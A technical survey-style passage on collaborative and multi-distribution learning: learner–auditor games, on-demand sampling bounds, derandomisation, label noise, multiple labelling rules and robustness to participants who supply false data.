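The difference in model class matters less if a randomised model is acceptable, because any collaborative learning problem then becomes convex. A finite list of classifiers isn't a convex set, since there is generally no classifier halfway between two others. A randomised model picks a classifier from the list with fixed probabilities each time it makes a prediction, so its expected loss is the average of the classifiers' losses, weighted by those probabilities. This loss is linear in the probabilities, and the possible probabilities form a simplex, which is a convex set.

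### The learner and the auditor

The algorithm treats the problem as a game between a learner, who chooses a model p that may be randomised, and an auditor, who chooses weights q for the groups. The learner tries to minimise L(p, q), the loss of p on the mixture of groups with weights q. The auditor tries to maximise it by putting weight on groups where p does badly.

Suppose that neither player could gain more than ε by changing its choice while the other player's choice stays the same. Such a pair (p, q) is an ε-equilibrium, and its p solves the learning problem:

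- The worst-group loss of p is at most L(p, q) + ε. Otherwise the auditor could gain more than ε by putting all the weight on p's worst group.
- L(p, q) is at most OPT + ε. The best single model in F loses at most OPT on every group, and therefore on the mixture q, so otherwise the learner could gain more than ε by switching to it.

Together these give a worst-group loss of at most OPT + 2ε.

To find such a pair, the two players play T rounds, each using a no-regret algorithm. A player's hindsight regret is its average loss over the rounds minus the average loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. This is different from the regret on a group. A no-regret algorithm drives hindsight regret towards zero whatever the other player does. One such algorithm is Hedge, which weights the options by essentially the same exponential rule that group DRO uses for its groups. With k options and full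 information, Hedge's hindsight regret falls to ε after about (log k)/ε² rounds.

Let p̄ and q̄ be the averages of the two players' choices, and V the average loss over the rounds. If both hindsight regrets are at most ε, then

max over i of L_i(p̄) ≤ V + ε ≤ min over f in F of L(f, q̄) + 2ε

The first inequality is the auditor's guarantee and the second is the learner's. The values of the best responses to p̄ and q̄ therefore differ by at most 2ε, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the averages.

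The averaging is necessary because the model in every single round can do badly on one of the groups. Suppose F contains two models, one with a loss of 0 on group 1 and 0.6 on group 2, and another with the reverse. When the auditor favours group 2, the learner switches to the second model, and the auditor then switches back to group 1. This cycle can repeat forever, and in every round the current model has a loss of 0.6 on one of the groups. But a model that uses each of the two half the time has an average loss of only 0.3 on each group.

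### One example for the learner, k for the auditor

Both players estimate these losses from samples because the distributions are unknown. The auditor needs many more samples than the other player.

In each round the learner needs to estimate how well every model in F would have done on the auditor's mixture. It draws a group i with probability q_i, draws one example from P_i, and evaluates every model on that example. This gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, and the noise averages out over the rounds.

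The auditor needs the loss of one model on every group. An example from one hospital can't be used to estimate the model's loss at another, so full information takes k examples per round, one from each group. If both players use Hedge, the game lasts about (log|F| + log k)/ε² rounds, where |F| is the number of models, and therefore uses about k(log|F| + log k)/ε² examples in total.

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao remove this factor with an algorithm for bandit problems, in which a gambler sees the payout only of the slot machine just played. The algorithm, Exp3, draws one group and one example from it. It then divides the loss on that example by the probability of having drawn that group (plus a small constant, to stop the ratio from becoming enormous). If a group has a probability of 0.02 and the model makes a mistake, Exp3 records a loss of about 50 for that group and 0 for the rest. These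 estimates are close to right on average but very noisy, so the auditor now needs about k log k/ε² rounds instead of log k/ε². Each round costs only two examples, however, one for each player. The total is on the order of

(log|F| + k log(k/δ)) / ε²

In the bandit version, the number of groups adds to the number of examples needed instead of multiplying it. With 50 groups, ε = δ = 0.05 and log|F| = 1,000 (enough for models described by about 1,440 bits), the bandit version needs about 540,000 examples and the full-information version about 20 million, ignoring constants. The same paper proves a lower bound that matches the bandit version's rate up to a constant when k is no larger than about log|F|.

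Convex group DRO problems benefit in the same way. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) traces the improvement. Let D be the diameter of the parameter set and G a bound on how fast the loss changes with the parameters. The guarantee of Sagawa and colleagues corresponds to about k²(G²D² + log k)/ε² examples, and by 2023 other researchers had reduced this to (G²D² + k log k)/ε². For ten groups (k = 10) and GD = 1, the factor multiplying 1/ε² falls from 330 to 24.

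### Infinite model classes

A learner that uses Hedge must keep a weight for every model, so the argument above covers only finite classes. Even the class of straight-line classifiers in the plane is infinite.

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao first dealt with this by building a finite stand-in for F, which takes about d/ε examples from every group and adds about dk/ε to the total. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) instead has the learner run ERM on the auditor's current mixture in every round. This takes about d/ε² fresh examples per round for about (log k)/ε² rounds, or about d/ε⁴ in total. The paper poses as an open problem whether about (d + k)/ε² examples would be enough.

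In December 2023, *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues) and *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng) independently showed that it could. The first paper's bound matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors, and the second's matches it up to a slightly larger factor. *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (2026) still cites both for the nearly optimal rates. The table compares the bounds for d = 100, k = 50 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms.

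| | Bound | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One group on its own | d/ε² | 40,000 |
| All groups, fixed sampling | kd/ε² | 2,000,000 |
| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao | (d + k)/ε² + dk/ε | 160,000 |
| Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao | d/ε⁴ + k/ε² | 16,020,000 |
| Zhang, Zhan and colleagues; Peng | (d + k)/ε² | 60,000 |

Learning all 50 groups takes only 50% more samples than learning one. The bound with the d/ε⁴ term is worse than fixed sampling unless there are more than 1/ε² = 400 groups.

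Zhang, Zhan and colleagues reduce the number of examples needed by reusing them. Their learner also runs ERM in every round, but on a growing pool of examples. The number of examples from each group is proportional to the largest weight the auditor has given it so far. The algorithm adds to the pool only when some group's weight reaches twice the level the pool allows for. The total is therefore about (d + k)/ε² times the sum of the groups' largest weights. If every group held all the weight at some point, that sum would be k and reusing examples would not reduce the total.

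The hardest part of the proof shows that the sum grows only logarithmically. Hedge changes the weights slowly, so a group takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds to rise from an eighth of the weight to a quarter. The game lasts only about (log k)/ε² rounds, and at most eight groups can hold an eighth of the weight at once, so only about log k groups can reach a quarter. Smaller weights require a more delicate version of this argument, which treats groups that rise together as one.

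Peng reduces the number of rounds instead. The auditor needs many rounds when the group losses within a round are far apart. Peng's algorithm first discards any model with a high loss on some collection of groups that holds at least half the weight. It then runs a coarser copy of the original algorithm on the remaining models, which narrows the spread of losses from 1 to about √ε. This improves the dependence on ε from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³. Using the improved algorithm as the coarse copy gives 1/ε^(8/3), and further repetitions approach 1/ε². However, the running time grows exponentially, whereas the algorithm of Zhang, Zhan and colleagues needs only an efficient way to run ERM.

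The figure of 60,000 shows how the required number of examples scales, but it isn't a practical estimate. With the constants that Zhang, Zhan and colleagues use in their algorithm, the pool in this case would contain at least 35 trillion examples. They presumably chose those constants to keep the proof manageable. A tuned version might need far fewer examples, but the theorem doesn't establish how many it would need.

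### What on-demand sampling saves

A learner that fixes its sample sizes in advance needs about kd/ε² examples, because any group could be the hard one. Suppose that 400 examples are enough for each of 49 of the 50 groups, while the other group needs 40,000. A learner that doesn't know which group is hard has to take 40,000 from each, or 2 million in total. With on-demand sampling, it can take 400 from every group, find the one where the model still does badly and take 40,000 more from there, for a total of 60,000. In real problems the difficulty may be spread over several groups, but the learner in the game finds them in much the same way.

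Peng notes that estimating every model's loss on every group to within ε also takes kd/ε² examples. The game instead estimates losses only for the mixtures that the auditor plays and the models that the learner plays in response.

The reduction in sample size depends on being able to request more data from a chosen group. A developer can still run the game on a fixed dataset, but the faster convergence then applies to the worst-group training loss. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao point out that learning from data collected in advance still requires dk/ε² samples. The learner also needs more draws if the groups are subsets of one population and it can only sample from the whole population. It then has to discard everyone outside the group it wants, so a group that makes up 2% of the population takes about 50 draws per useful example.

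The reduction in samples is also specific to the worst-group objective. Wegel and colleagues consider a learner that wants the best model for every possible weighting of the groups. These weightings include each group on its own, so the learner has to solve all k problems separately, and on-demand sampling doesn't reduce the number of samples below kd/ε².

### Sampling in batches

In its original form, the game chooses a group afresh for every example. Labelling rarely works like that, because it is more practical to commission a batch, wait for the results and then decide on the next batch. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, study how many batches are necessary. The algorithm of Zhang, Zhan and colleagues has a bound of about log k/ε² batches, or 1,600 in the running example. The new algorithm needs about √k, which is 7 for 50 groups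 if we ignore logarithms, and it still uses only about (d + k)/ε² examples. (If F contains a perfect model, about log k batches are enough.)

They recast the problem as a search for the group weights that are hardest for the learner, meaning those that maximise the lowest loss a model in F can achieve on the weighted mixture. This lowest loss is a concave function of the weights. The learner can estimate it accurately only where groups with few examples have small weights, and each new batch enlarges this region. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao prove that every algorithm that searches in this way needs a number of rounds that grows as a power of k, so reducing the number of batches to roughly log k would require a different approach.

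### Problems that are easier than the worst case

All these rates describe the hardest problems, and practical ones may have features that make them easier. The lower bound for convex group DRO, for instance, comes from problems in which the groups' losses are extremely close together. Nguyen and colleagues study the opposite case, which they call sparsity. A problem is (λ, β)-sparse if, for every setting of the parameters, there is a set of at most β groups whose losses all exceed those of the other groups by at least λ. The auditor can then ignore the other groups in that round. For a model with m parameters, the number of examples is about

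km/λ² + (G²D² + β)/ε²

The first term covers the examples needed to find out which groups matter, and the second has β in place of k. With 50 groups, ten parameters, GD = 1, λ = 0.2, β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the total is about 72,500 examples, compared with 510,000 without sparsity. With a million parameters, the first term alone would be over a billion. Nguyen and colleagues also give a bound without m, for cases where ε is much smaller than λ. In their experiments the condition held for models near the best one, but the theorem requires it for every setting of the parameters.

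Error can also fall faster with more data when the best model's worst-group loss is well below the others'. *Distribution-Dependent Rates for Multi-Distribution Learning* (Hanashiro and Jaillet, 2023) assumes a finite class and defines a model's gap as its worst-group loss minus OPT. If the learner takes n examples from each group and chooses the model with the lowest estimated worst-group loss, a model with gap g adds about g × exp(−n g²) to the expected error. For a gap of 0.1, going from 500 to 1,000 examples per group divides this term by about 150. A general bound that shrinks as 1/√n would fall only by a factor of 1.4.

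This exponential improvement doesn't require on-demand sampling, but Hanashiro and Jaillet's theorem for equal sampling applies only above a minimum sample size. For 50 groups and a smallest gap of 0.1, that minimum is about 25,000 examples per group, or 1.25 million in total. They also give an adaptive method, which uses a bandit algorithm to look for each model's worst group and can make better use of the gaps.

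### Why the output is randomised

The game's guarantee applies to the average over its rounds. In a convex problem, averaging the parameters produces a single model whose loss is no higher than the average loss. Yes-or-no classifiers generally can't be averaged in this way, so the output is a randomised model that uses one of the classifiers from the game, chosen at random, for each prediction. Such a model could give different diagnoses for the same medical scan if it were run twice.

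Requiring the algorithm to return one ordinary model from F can eliminate the entire saving in examples. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any algorithm with this restriction needs on the order of kd/ε² examples on some problems.

Drawing one classifier from the mixture and keeping it doesn't work either. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example with k possible inputs, all with the correct label 1. Group i always produces input i, and classifier i is wrong only on that input. A uniform mixture of the k classifiers has a loss of 1/k on every group, which is 2% for 50 groups, but each classifier in it is always wrong on one of the groups.

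With three or more groups, a majority vote of the models would be right on every input in that example. A vote is deterministic, but it usually lies outside F, in which case the lower bound for single models from F doesn't apply to it. A vote is wrong on an example only if at least half the models are wrong, so its loss is at most twice that of the randomised model, but it can come close to this limit. If 51% of the models are wrong on the same 40% of examples and all models are right on the rest, the randomised model has a loss of 20.4% and the vote has a loss of 40%. The guarantee for the vote is therefore about 2·OPT + ε, which is good when OPT is zero but no better than a coin toss when OPT is 25% or more.

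Larsen and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can remove the randomness in general, under a standard assumption in complexity theory (that efficient randomised algorithms can't solve all NP problems). Their proof uses pairs of groups that share a set of inputs, all labelled 1 in one group and 0 in the other. A deterministic model has a loss of one half on both groups only if it predicts 1 on exactly half the set, and any imbalance makes the loss larger on one group. With many overlapping sets, finding a model with a low worst-group loss means finding a labelling that splits every set nearly in half, which is known to be hard even approximately. A randomised model avoids this problem by tossing a coin for every input. The difficulty remains even if the learner knows all the distributions exactly and can run ERM efficiently, so more data wouldn't help.

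The proof depends on groups that give the same input different labels. Larsen and colleagues show that if the conditional distribution of the label is the same in every group, an efficient algorithm can turn the randomised model into a deterministic one. It draws a classifier separately for each possible input and then keeps that choice. With many inputs, the lucky and unlucky draws nearly cancel out within each group. A few very common inputs could upset this balance, so the algorithm first identifies them from about 1/ε² examples per group and treats them separately. The result requires a finite set of possible inputs, which is a mild restriction for data stored on a computer. In this result, the assumption that the groups agree doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

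### Labels from every group

The number of examples falls from 2,000,000 to 60,000 only because the learner can choose where to sample next. The reduction doesn't require the groups to resemble each other, since both figures are for the same problem with the same possible conflicts between groups. On-demand sampling reduces the total number of labels, but the learner still has to sample every group.

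The lower bound of Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao shows why. In the simplest case there is only one possible input, so a model can only answer 0 or 1. For ε = 0.05, an ordinary group has the label 1 with probability 0.40, and there may be one odd group where the probability is 0.70. If all groups are ordinary, the better answer is 0, with a loss of 0.40. If there is an odd group, answering 0 gives a loss of 0.70 there, so the better answer is 1, with a worst-group loss of 0.60. The learner therefore has to find out whether an odd group exists, and it could be any of the k. For general ε the two probabilities differ by 6ε, so checking one group takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, and checking all k takes on the order of k/ε².

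This label requirement is the k/ε² term in the rates above, which comes to about 400 labels per group at ε = 0.05, ignoring constants. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that with noisy labels the requirement can remain even if one rule in F is best for every group, provided d is at least about 1/ε. Unlabelled data can't replace these labels in the example with the odd group, because all the groups have the same input and differ only in their labels.

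## Collaborative learning when groups share one labelling rule

The example with the odd group is hard because its groups label the same input differently. Hospitals that all diagnose by the same criteria don't conflict in this way, however different their patients are. In *Collaborative PAC Learning*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017) assume that one unknown rule f* in F labels every example in every group correctly. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning an error of at most ε with high probability.) The marginals of the k groups can differ in any way, and the learner can choose which group to sample next.

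Under this assumption, OPT and every group's best-in-class loss L*_i are zero, so worst-group loss, regret and excess risk are equal.

Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), among others, also use the name "collaborative learning" for the agnostic problem. An agnostic learner also works when a perfect rule exists, but its guarantee needs about (d + k)/ε² examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with d = 1,000, k = 50 and ε = 0.01, that is 10.5 million examples, compared with about 105,000 for methods that rely on the perfect rule.

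Even when groups share a labelling rule, one group's labels may not be enough to learn the rule for the others. Suppose that F contains the cutoff rules on a number line and the true cutoff is 50. If one group's inputs all lie between 0 and 10, its labels are all 0, and every cutoff above 10 fits them. No number of examples from this group would help the learner label a second group with inputs between 40 and 60. The learner therefore has to sample every group, but it can take far fewer examples from most of them than it would need to train a model on each group alone.

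### Train, test and retire

If each of the k groups trains its own model, they need about kd/ε examples in total. Blum and colleagues define the overhead as this total divided by the number of examples a single group needs, so learning separately has an overhead of k. They study two versions of the problem. In the personalised version, each group can receive a different model, as when the branches of a department store each decide what to stock. In the centralised version, all groups receive the same model, as when several hospitals want a common test for a disease.

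The personalised algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw about d/ε examples from an even mixture of the unsolved groups, and find a model in F that fits them all.
2. Draw about 1/ε fresh examples from each unsolved group and count the model's mistakes.
3. Assign the model to every group where it was wrong on at most 3ε/4 of these examples, and retire those groups.
4. Return to step 1 with the groups that are left.

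The training sample in step 1 is large enough to bring the error on the mixture down to ε/4, which is 0.025 for ε = 0.1. The error on an even mixture is the average of the errors on its groups. If more than half the groups had errors above 0.05, they alone would push the average above 0.025. So the model has an error of at most 0.05 on at least half the groups.

The learner needs the test because it doesn't know which groups these are. The threshold of 0.075 lies between 0.05 and 0.1, so with high probability every group with an error of at most 0.05 passes and every group with an error above 0.1 fails. A group between the two may pass or fail. Either result is acceptable, because its model is already good enough and failing only keeps the group for another round. At least half the unsolved groups therefore pass in each round. Starting from 50 groups, at most 25 are left after one round,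 then 12, 6, 3, 1 and none, so six rounds are enough. For k groups, the algorithm needs about log k rounds.

The saving comes from the difference between learning a model and checking one. Learning takes about d/ε examples because the data has to rule out every bad model in F. A check concerns one fixed model, so it takes only about 1/ε examples, however large d is. With 50 groups, the algorithm learns six times and runs at most 97 checks, whereas separate training means learning 50 times. Apart from logarithms, the total is

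(d + k)/ε

which gives the figure of 105,000 above. Separate training takes 5 million.

For 50 groups, the constants and logarithms greatly reduce the saving. Reaching an error of ε/4 takes about four times as many examples as reaching ε, and the algorithm does so up to six times. Its training samples therefore total about 24 times what one group needs, so the saving over separate training is closer to a factor of two than to 48. The advantage grows with the number of groups. For 1,000 groups, ten rounds need about 40 times as many examples as one group, compared with 1,000 times for separate training.

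Blum and colleagues prove that some logarithmic overhead is unavoidable when k and d are about equal. In their example, each group has either its own rare input, drawn with probability 2ε, or none. A rare input's label could be 0 or 1, and data from other groups gives no information about it. For ε = 0.05, a learner needs 29 draws to be 95% sure of seeing one group's rare input. To be 95% sure of seeing the rare inputs of 50 groups, it needs about 66 draws from each, because there are more chances to miss one.

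### One model for all the groups

Combining the personalised models into a single model by majority vote can fail. A group that retires in the first round has one good model. The other five were trained without any of its data, and they can outvote the good one.

Blum and colleagues therefore never drop a group, and they ensure that at least 60% of the models are good for each group, where "good" means an error of at most ε/6. Suppose there are 30 models and at least 18 are good for a certain hospital. The majority vote can be wrong about a scan only if at least 15 models are wrong about it. At most 12 models are bad, so at least 3 of the good ones must be wrong too. The errors of 18 good models add up to at most 18 × ε/6 = 3ε, so three or more of them can be wrong together on at most a fraction ε of the scans. A vote can double the error of a randomised model when OPT is large, but this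 does not matter here because the individual errors are small.

The algorithm from 2017 sorts the groups into classes by how many models have failed on them so far, and draws a full training sample from every class. There are up to about log k classes in each of about log k rounds, so the overhead is ln² k. *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) and *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (Nguyễn and Zakynthinou, 2018) independently reduced it to ln k. Both give every group a weight, draw one training sample per round from the weighted mixture, and double the weight of each group on which the new model fails, which is similar to the group DRO update but cruder.

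The proof compares the weight of one group with the total. In the version by Nguyễn and Zakynthinou, the model in each round is accurate enough on the mixture that the groups it fails on hold at most an eighth of the weight. Doubling their weights raises the total by a factor of at most 9/8. With 50 groups that start at weight 1, the total after 30 rounds is at most 50 × (9/8)^30, or about 1,712. If 11 models failed on a group, its weight would be at least 2^11 = 2,048, more than the total. So for each group, at most 10 of the 30 models fail and at least 20 are good.

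The vote usually lies outside F, which is useful. Blum and colleagues give an example in which a learner can fail if it returns any model in F that fits all the data. Let F contain every rule that answers 1 on at most d inputs, and suppose the true answer is always 0. Each group has its own d rare inputs, whose total probability is 2ε. If the learner has seen fewer than half of one group's rare inputs, some rule in F answers 1 on exactly the unseen ones. That rule fits all the data but has an error above ε on the group. To exclude every such rule, the learner has to see at least half the rare inputs in every group, which takes about dk/ε examples.

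However, a single model can't be this bad on two groups, because it would need more than d/2 wrong answers on each and can give at most d in total. Every model that fits the data is therefore good for all groups except at most one. The vote works because reweighting keeps the models from failing on the same group too often.

Producing one model was also harder in the agnostic problem. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao showed that about (d + k)/ε² examples suffice for personalised models before anyone had shown this for a centralised one, and they identify combining models as the main difficulty. However, personalised models are usable only if we know which group a new case belongs to.

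Chen and colleagues also tested the reweighting method with decision trees on several datasets split into groups. They measured how many examples each method needed for every group's error to meet a given target in at least 90 of 100 runs. When they split simulated data for a gamma-ray telescope into ten groups at random, equal sampling needed the fewest examples, because the groups were all alike and the other methods had to divide their examples among several models. When one group differed from nine identical ones, reweighting needed fewer examples. It also beat both equal sampling and the 2017 algorithm in nearly all the other tests, although the team tuned the constants of both collaborative methods instead of using the values from the proofs.

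An algorithm that needs few labels in total can still be unfair to one participant. Chen and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the group that the algorithm samples most provides on the order of k times the average number of labels, which is a large share of the total. They leave open whether another algorithm could spread the work more evenly without increasing the total.

### Fewer rounds and less communication

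As in the agnostic problem, the saving depends on choosing later samples based on earlier ones. A learner that can't do this needs on the order of dk/ε examples, even though the groups share a perfect rule. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao show that with r rounds of sampling, about d·k^(2/r)/ε + k/ε examples are enough, and that a factor of k raised to a power of order 1/r is unavoidable.

The lower bound uses groups of very different difficulty. Suppose that, of 100 groups, one needs 1,000 examples, ten need 100 each, and the other 89 need 10 each, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Examples from one group give no information about the others. A learner with three rounds can take 10 examples from every group, then 100 from each of the 11 groups that turn out to need more, and finally 1,000 from the hardest, for a total of 3,100.

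A learner with two rounds has to skip a step. It can take 10 examples from every group and then 1,000 from each of the remaining 11, for a total of 12,000, or it can take 100 from every group and then 1,000 from the hardest group, for a total of 11,000. With one round, it has to take 1,000 from every group, for a total of 100,000.

A few rounds bring much of the benefit. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao show that three rounds can reduce the number of examples needed to about (d√k + k)/ε. For d = 1,000, k = 50 and ε = 0.01, this is 712,000, compared with 5 million for one round and 105,000 for about log k rounds.

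Participants may also care about how much data they send. Blum, Heinecke and Reyzin (2020), in *Communication-Aware Collaborative Learning*, count the examples that leave the participants' machines. The personalised algorithm sends its whole training sample, about d/ε examples in each round. They replace step 1 with distributed boosting, in which participants keep most of their data and send only about d examples at a time, chosen to emphasise those the current models get wrong. Repeating this about log(1/ε) times gives an accurate model for the mixture. In the running example, each round then sends about 4,600 examples instead of 100,000, ignoring constants, and the number of labels stays about the same. Separate training sends no examples, so participants who collaborate still give up some privacy in order to need fewer labels. In the paper's setting, every participant also sees everything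 the others send.

### A shared rule with noisy labels

Real labels contain mistakes even when everyone is trying to follow the same rule. Hanashiro and colleagues still assume that one rule f* in F is best for every group, but they allow the label of any input in group i to differ from f*'s prediction with probability up to η_i. Because η_i is below one half, f* remains the best possible predictor.

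For a single group, ERM needs about d/(ε(1 − 2η)) examples under this kind of noise, so a noise rate of 25% only doubles the requirement. But Hanashiro and colleagues prove that (d + k)/ε examples are no longer enough for k groups, even when each group can have its own model.

Label noise makes it harder to test whether a model is good. Without noise, the test needs about 1/ε examples. With 25% noise, f* itself has an error rate of 25%, so for ε = 0.01 the test has to distinguish an error rate of 25% from one of 26%. This takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, or 10,000.

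The learner can also test a model by comparing it with a reference model already known to be nearly optimal for the group. Where the two models agree, a wrong label counts against both, so the noise cancels and only the disagreements matter. On each input where a model disagrees with f*, f* matches the label 75% of the time and the model 25%. A model that is worse by 0.01 must therefore disagree with f* on 2% of the inputs, or about one example in 50, so on the order of 1/ε examples are enough for the comparison. But training the reference model takes d/ε examples from that group, which is what collaboration should avoid.

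The learner can choose the cheaper method, so certifying a model costs about

min(1/ε², d/ε)

labels per group. Hanashiro and colleagues show that no test can do substantially better in the worst case. Nor can a learner get round the problem by never testing. If it could find a nearly optimal model for every group with fewer labels, those models could serve as references, and testing would become cheap too. With k groups, the fault in a model might concern only one of them, and labels from the others don't show which. The cost of testing therefore applies to every group.

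For d = 1,000, k = 50 and ε = 0.01, the numbers of examples are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | Learning | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, no noise | 100,000 | 5,000 | 105,000 |
| Together, constant noise | 100,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Each group separately | 5,000,000 | – | 5,000,000 |

With noise, testing takes 100 times as many examples and goes from a small part of the total to most of it. Collaboration still reduces the total by a factor of about eight, but with a simpler model class it may not reduce it at all. If d is 50, for example, separate training takes 50 × 50/0.01 = 250,000 examples, while directly testing one model in every group takes 500,000. When d is below 1/ε, the lower bound is on the order of dk/ε, so no collaborative method can use far fewer examples than separate training. The algorithm of Hanashiro and colleagues compares how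 many examples the two approaches need at the start and trains separately if that takes fewer.

Testing a group takes far fewer labels when the noise rate is low. Their upper bound is about (ε + η)/ε² labels for a group with a noise rate of η. At ε = 0.01, this is 100 labels without noise, 200 at a noise rate of 1% and 2,600 at 25%. The table's figure of 10,000 labels per group omits the noise rate because it is treated as a constant. It is unclear whether this dependence on the noise rate is the best possible, because the matching lower bound is for constant noise.

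### When nobody knows the noise level

The test for noisy labels needs a target error rate, which depends on how many labels are wrong. A model that fails to match 27% of a hospital's labels is excellent if 27% of those labels are wrong, but poor if only 5% are. In their earlier work on noisy labels, Blum, Heinecke and Reyzin avoided this problem by assuming that the organiser knows every participant's noise rate.

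Hanashiro and colleagues show that a learner can do without this knowledge if every group has the same target, the error of f* on the noisiest group. The learner first guesses that this error is zero and runs the test. If fewer than half the unsolved groups pass, it raises the guess by ε/2, adds some examples to its existing ones and tests again. Reusing examples keeps the increase in the number needed to a logarithmic factor. The drawback is that a group with clean labels can count as solved with a model far worse than it could have had, as long as the model's error is below f*'s error on the noisiest group. The same problem led Agarwal and Zhang to train on regret.

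Competing with each group's own unknown noise level is harder, which accounts for the k√d/ε term in the sample complexity of regret. The proof uses a group with one common input and d rare inputs whose total probability is ε. In the first scenario, every input has the label 1 with probability 0.465, so always answering 0 is best. In the second, many of the rare inputs have the label 1 more than 51% of the time and the others have it less often. The average is still 0.465, but a model that always answers 0 is now too inaccurate.

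If the learner sees each rare input at most once, the labels look the same in both scenarios. It has to see some inputs more than once to notice that their labels lean towards 1. Among d equally likely inputs, the first repeat takes about √d draws, as in the birthday problem. Since only a fraction ε of the examples are rare inputs, this takes about √d/ε labels per group.

In the running example, the extra term is about 3,200 labels per group, or 158,000 in total, which is less than the 500,000 for ordinary testing. Even where the extra term exceeds the number of labels needed for testing, learning the model takes more labels still, unless k is above √d. But the extra term is only a lower bound, and Hanashiro and colleagues say the true requirement could be as high as dk/ε, in which case collaboration would have no advantage in the worst case. They also leave open what happens in all these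 noisy settings when the learner has to return a single model.

A learner can avoid the large number of examples needed for testing by accepting a weaker guarantee. Nguyễn and Zakynthinou give an algorithm for the case where no rule is perfect, with a worst-group loss of at most (2 + α)·OPT + ε for a chosen constant α. The number of examples grows with 1/ε, as it does without noise, rather than 1/ε². The guarantee is useful if the best rule is wrong on 1% of the labels in its worst group, since the learned rule is then wrong on at most a little over 2% plus ε. If the best rule is wrong on 25%, the guarantee is no better than tossing a coin. Small values of α also require many more examples, because the bound on the number of examples contains a factor of 1/α⁴, which is 10,000 for α = 0.1.

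### Several rules spread over the groups

The assumption can also fail without noise, when groups follow different labelling rules. For example, fifty hospitals might follow three different diagnostic guidelines, with no record of which hospital follows which. Deng and Qiao (2024) study this case in *Collaborative Learning with Different Labeling Functions*. They assume that F contains m rules such that, for every group, at least one of the rules has an error of at most ε. The learner doesn't know the rules or which groups they fit.

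Their method turns the problem back into one with a single rule. It adds the group's name to every input, so that an input becomes, for example, "hospital 17, this scan". A model in the new, larger class consists of m rules from F and a list that assigns one of them to each group. With the right list, one such model is accurate everywhere, and the learner can run a version of the personalised algorithm. The larger class has m rules to learn, and the list adds only a little to its VC dimension. Apart from logarithms, the number of examples is therefore about

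(md + k)/ε

For three rules in the running example, this is 305,000. With one rule it is 105,000 again, and with a different rule for every group it is about the same as for separate training. The learned models have error up to 8ε, but Deng and Qiao can replace the 8 with any constant above 1 by using more examples. The learner doesn't need to know m, since it can start with a small guess and raise it whenever it proves too low.

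It is less clear whether the logarithms are necessary. Deng and Qiao show that the leading term in the exact bound, md log(k/m)/ε, is necessary if learning with one shared rule takes d log k/ε examples. Chen and colleagues stated such a lower bound as a theorem in 2018, but Deng and Qiao describe it as an open problem, even in the easier case where all groups must receive the same model.

Computing time is the main obstacle. To fit the larger class, the learner has to find a good list of rules, and there are more than 10^23 ways to divide 50 groups among three rules. Deng and Qiao prove that, for any model class that meets a mild condition, deciding whether m rules can fit all the data is NP-hard when m is at least three. For some classes it is NP-hard even with two rules, although fitting one rule is easy.

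The task becomes easy when all groups have the same marginal. The learner can then train a model on one group and test it on the others. The model will also work on any group with the same rule, because the inputs have the same distribution, so the learner needs to train only about m models. This fails when the marginals differ, because a model can do badly on a group that follows the same rule but has unfamiliar inputs. Deng and Qiao give a second efficient method for model classes in which any set of examples that no model fits contains two that conflict. The learner can then draw a graph that links every two groups with conflicting data, and colour it so that linked groups have different colours. Groups of the same colour can share a model. With two rules, this is as sample-efficient as the general method. With three or more, finding the fewest colours is itself NP-hard, so the learner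 has to use more colours and therefore more examples.

### Participants who supply false data

In a training set, a hospital that honestly follows another guideline can be indistinguishable from one that sends false labels. They differ in whether the learner must find an accurate model for them. Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, assumes that up to b of the k participants can send any data, even after seeing everyone else's. One rule in F correctly labels all the data of the other, honest participants. The learner must find an accurate model for each honest participant, but not for the rest.

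If a participant may lie about its labels, no single model can be guaranteed to work for every honest participant, even with unlimited data. Suppose two participants each have only the input x, which participant 1 always labels 1 and participant 2 always labels 0. One of them is lying, but the data don't show which. A single model must choose one label for x, and that choice is wrong if the participant who gave the other label is the honest one. Personalised models avoid this problem because each participant can have a model that agrees with its own labels. The liar's model will be wrong, but only honest participants need accurate models.

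Qiao's algorithm changes the training step of the personalised method to look for a model in F that fits all the data from at least 90% of the unsolved participants. Such a model exists if at most 10% of these participants are false, because f* fits all the honest participants' data. The model found might also fit some false data. But it fails to fit the data of at most 10% of the unsolved participants, and at most 10% are false, so it fits the data of honest participants who make up at least 80% of those unsolved. By the same averaging argument as before, it is accurate for at least half the unsolved participants, all of them honest, who then pass the test and leave the unsolved set.

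False participants can refuse to pass, so their share of the unsolved group may rise. Once they could make up more than 10% of that group, the algorithm stops pooling data and trains a separate model for each remaining participant. With two false participants among 50, it pools data as long as at least 20 participants remain, so it trains separate models for at most 19. The overhead is on the order of b + ln k when k is at most about d, and Qiao proves that the dependence on b is unavoidable in the worst case. A few false participants therefore leave most of the saving intact, but if a fixed share of participants is false, the overhead grows in proportion to k, as it does without collaboration.

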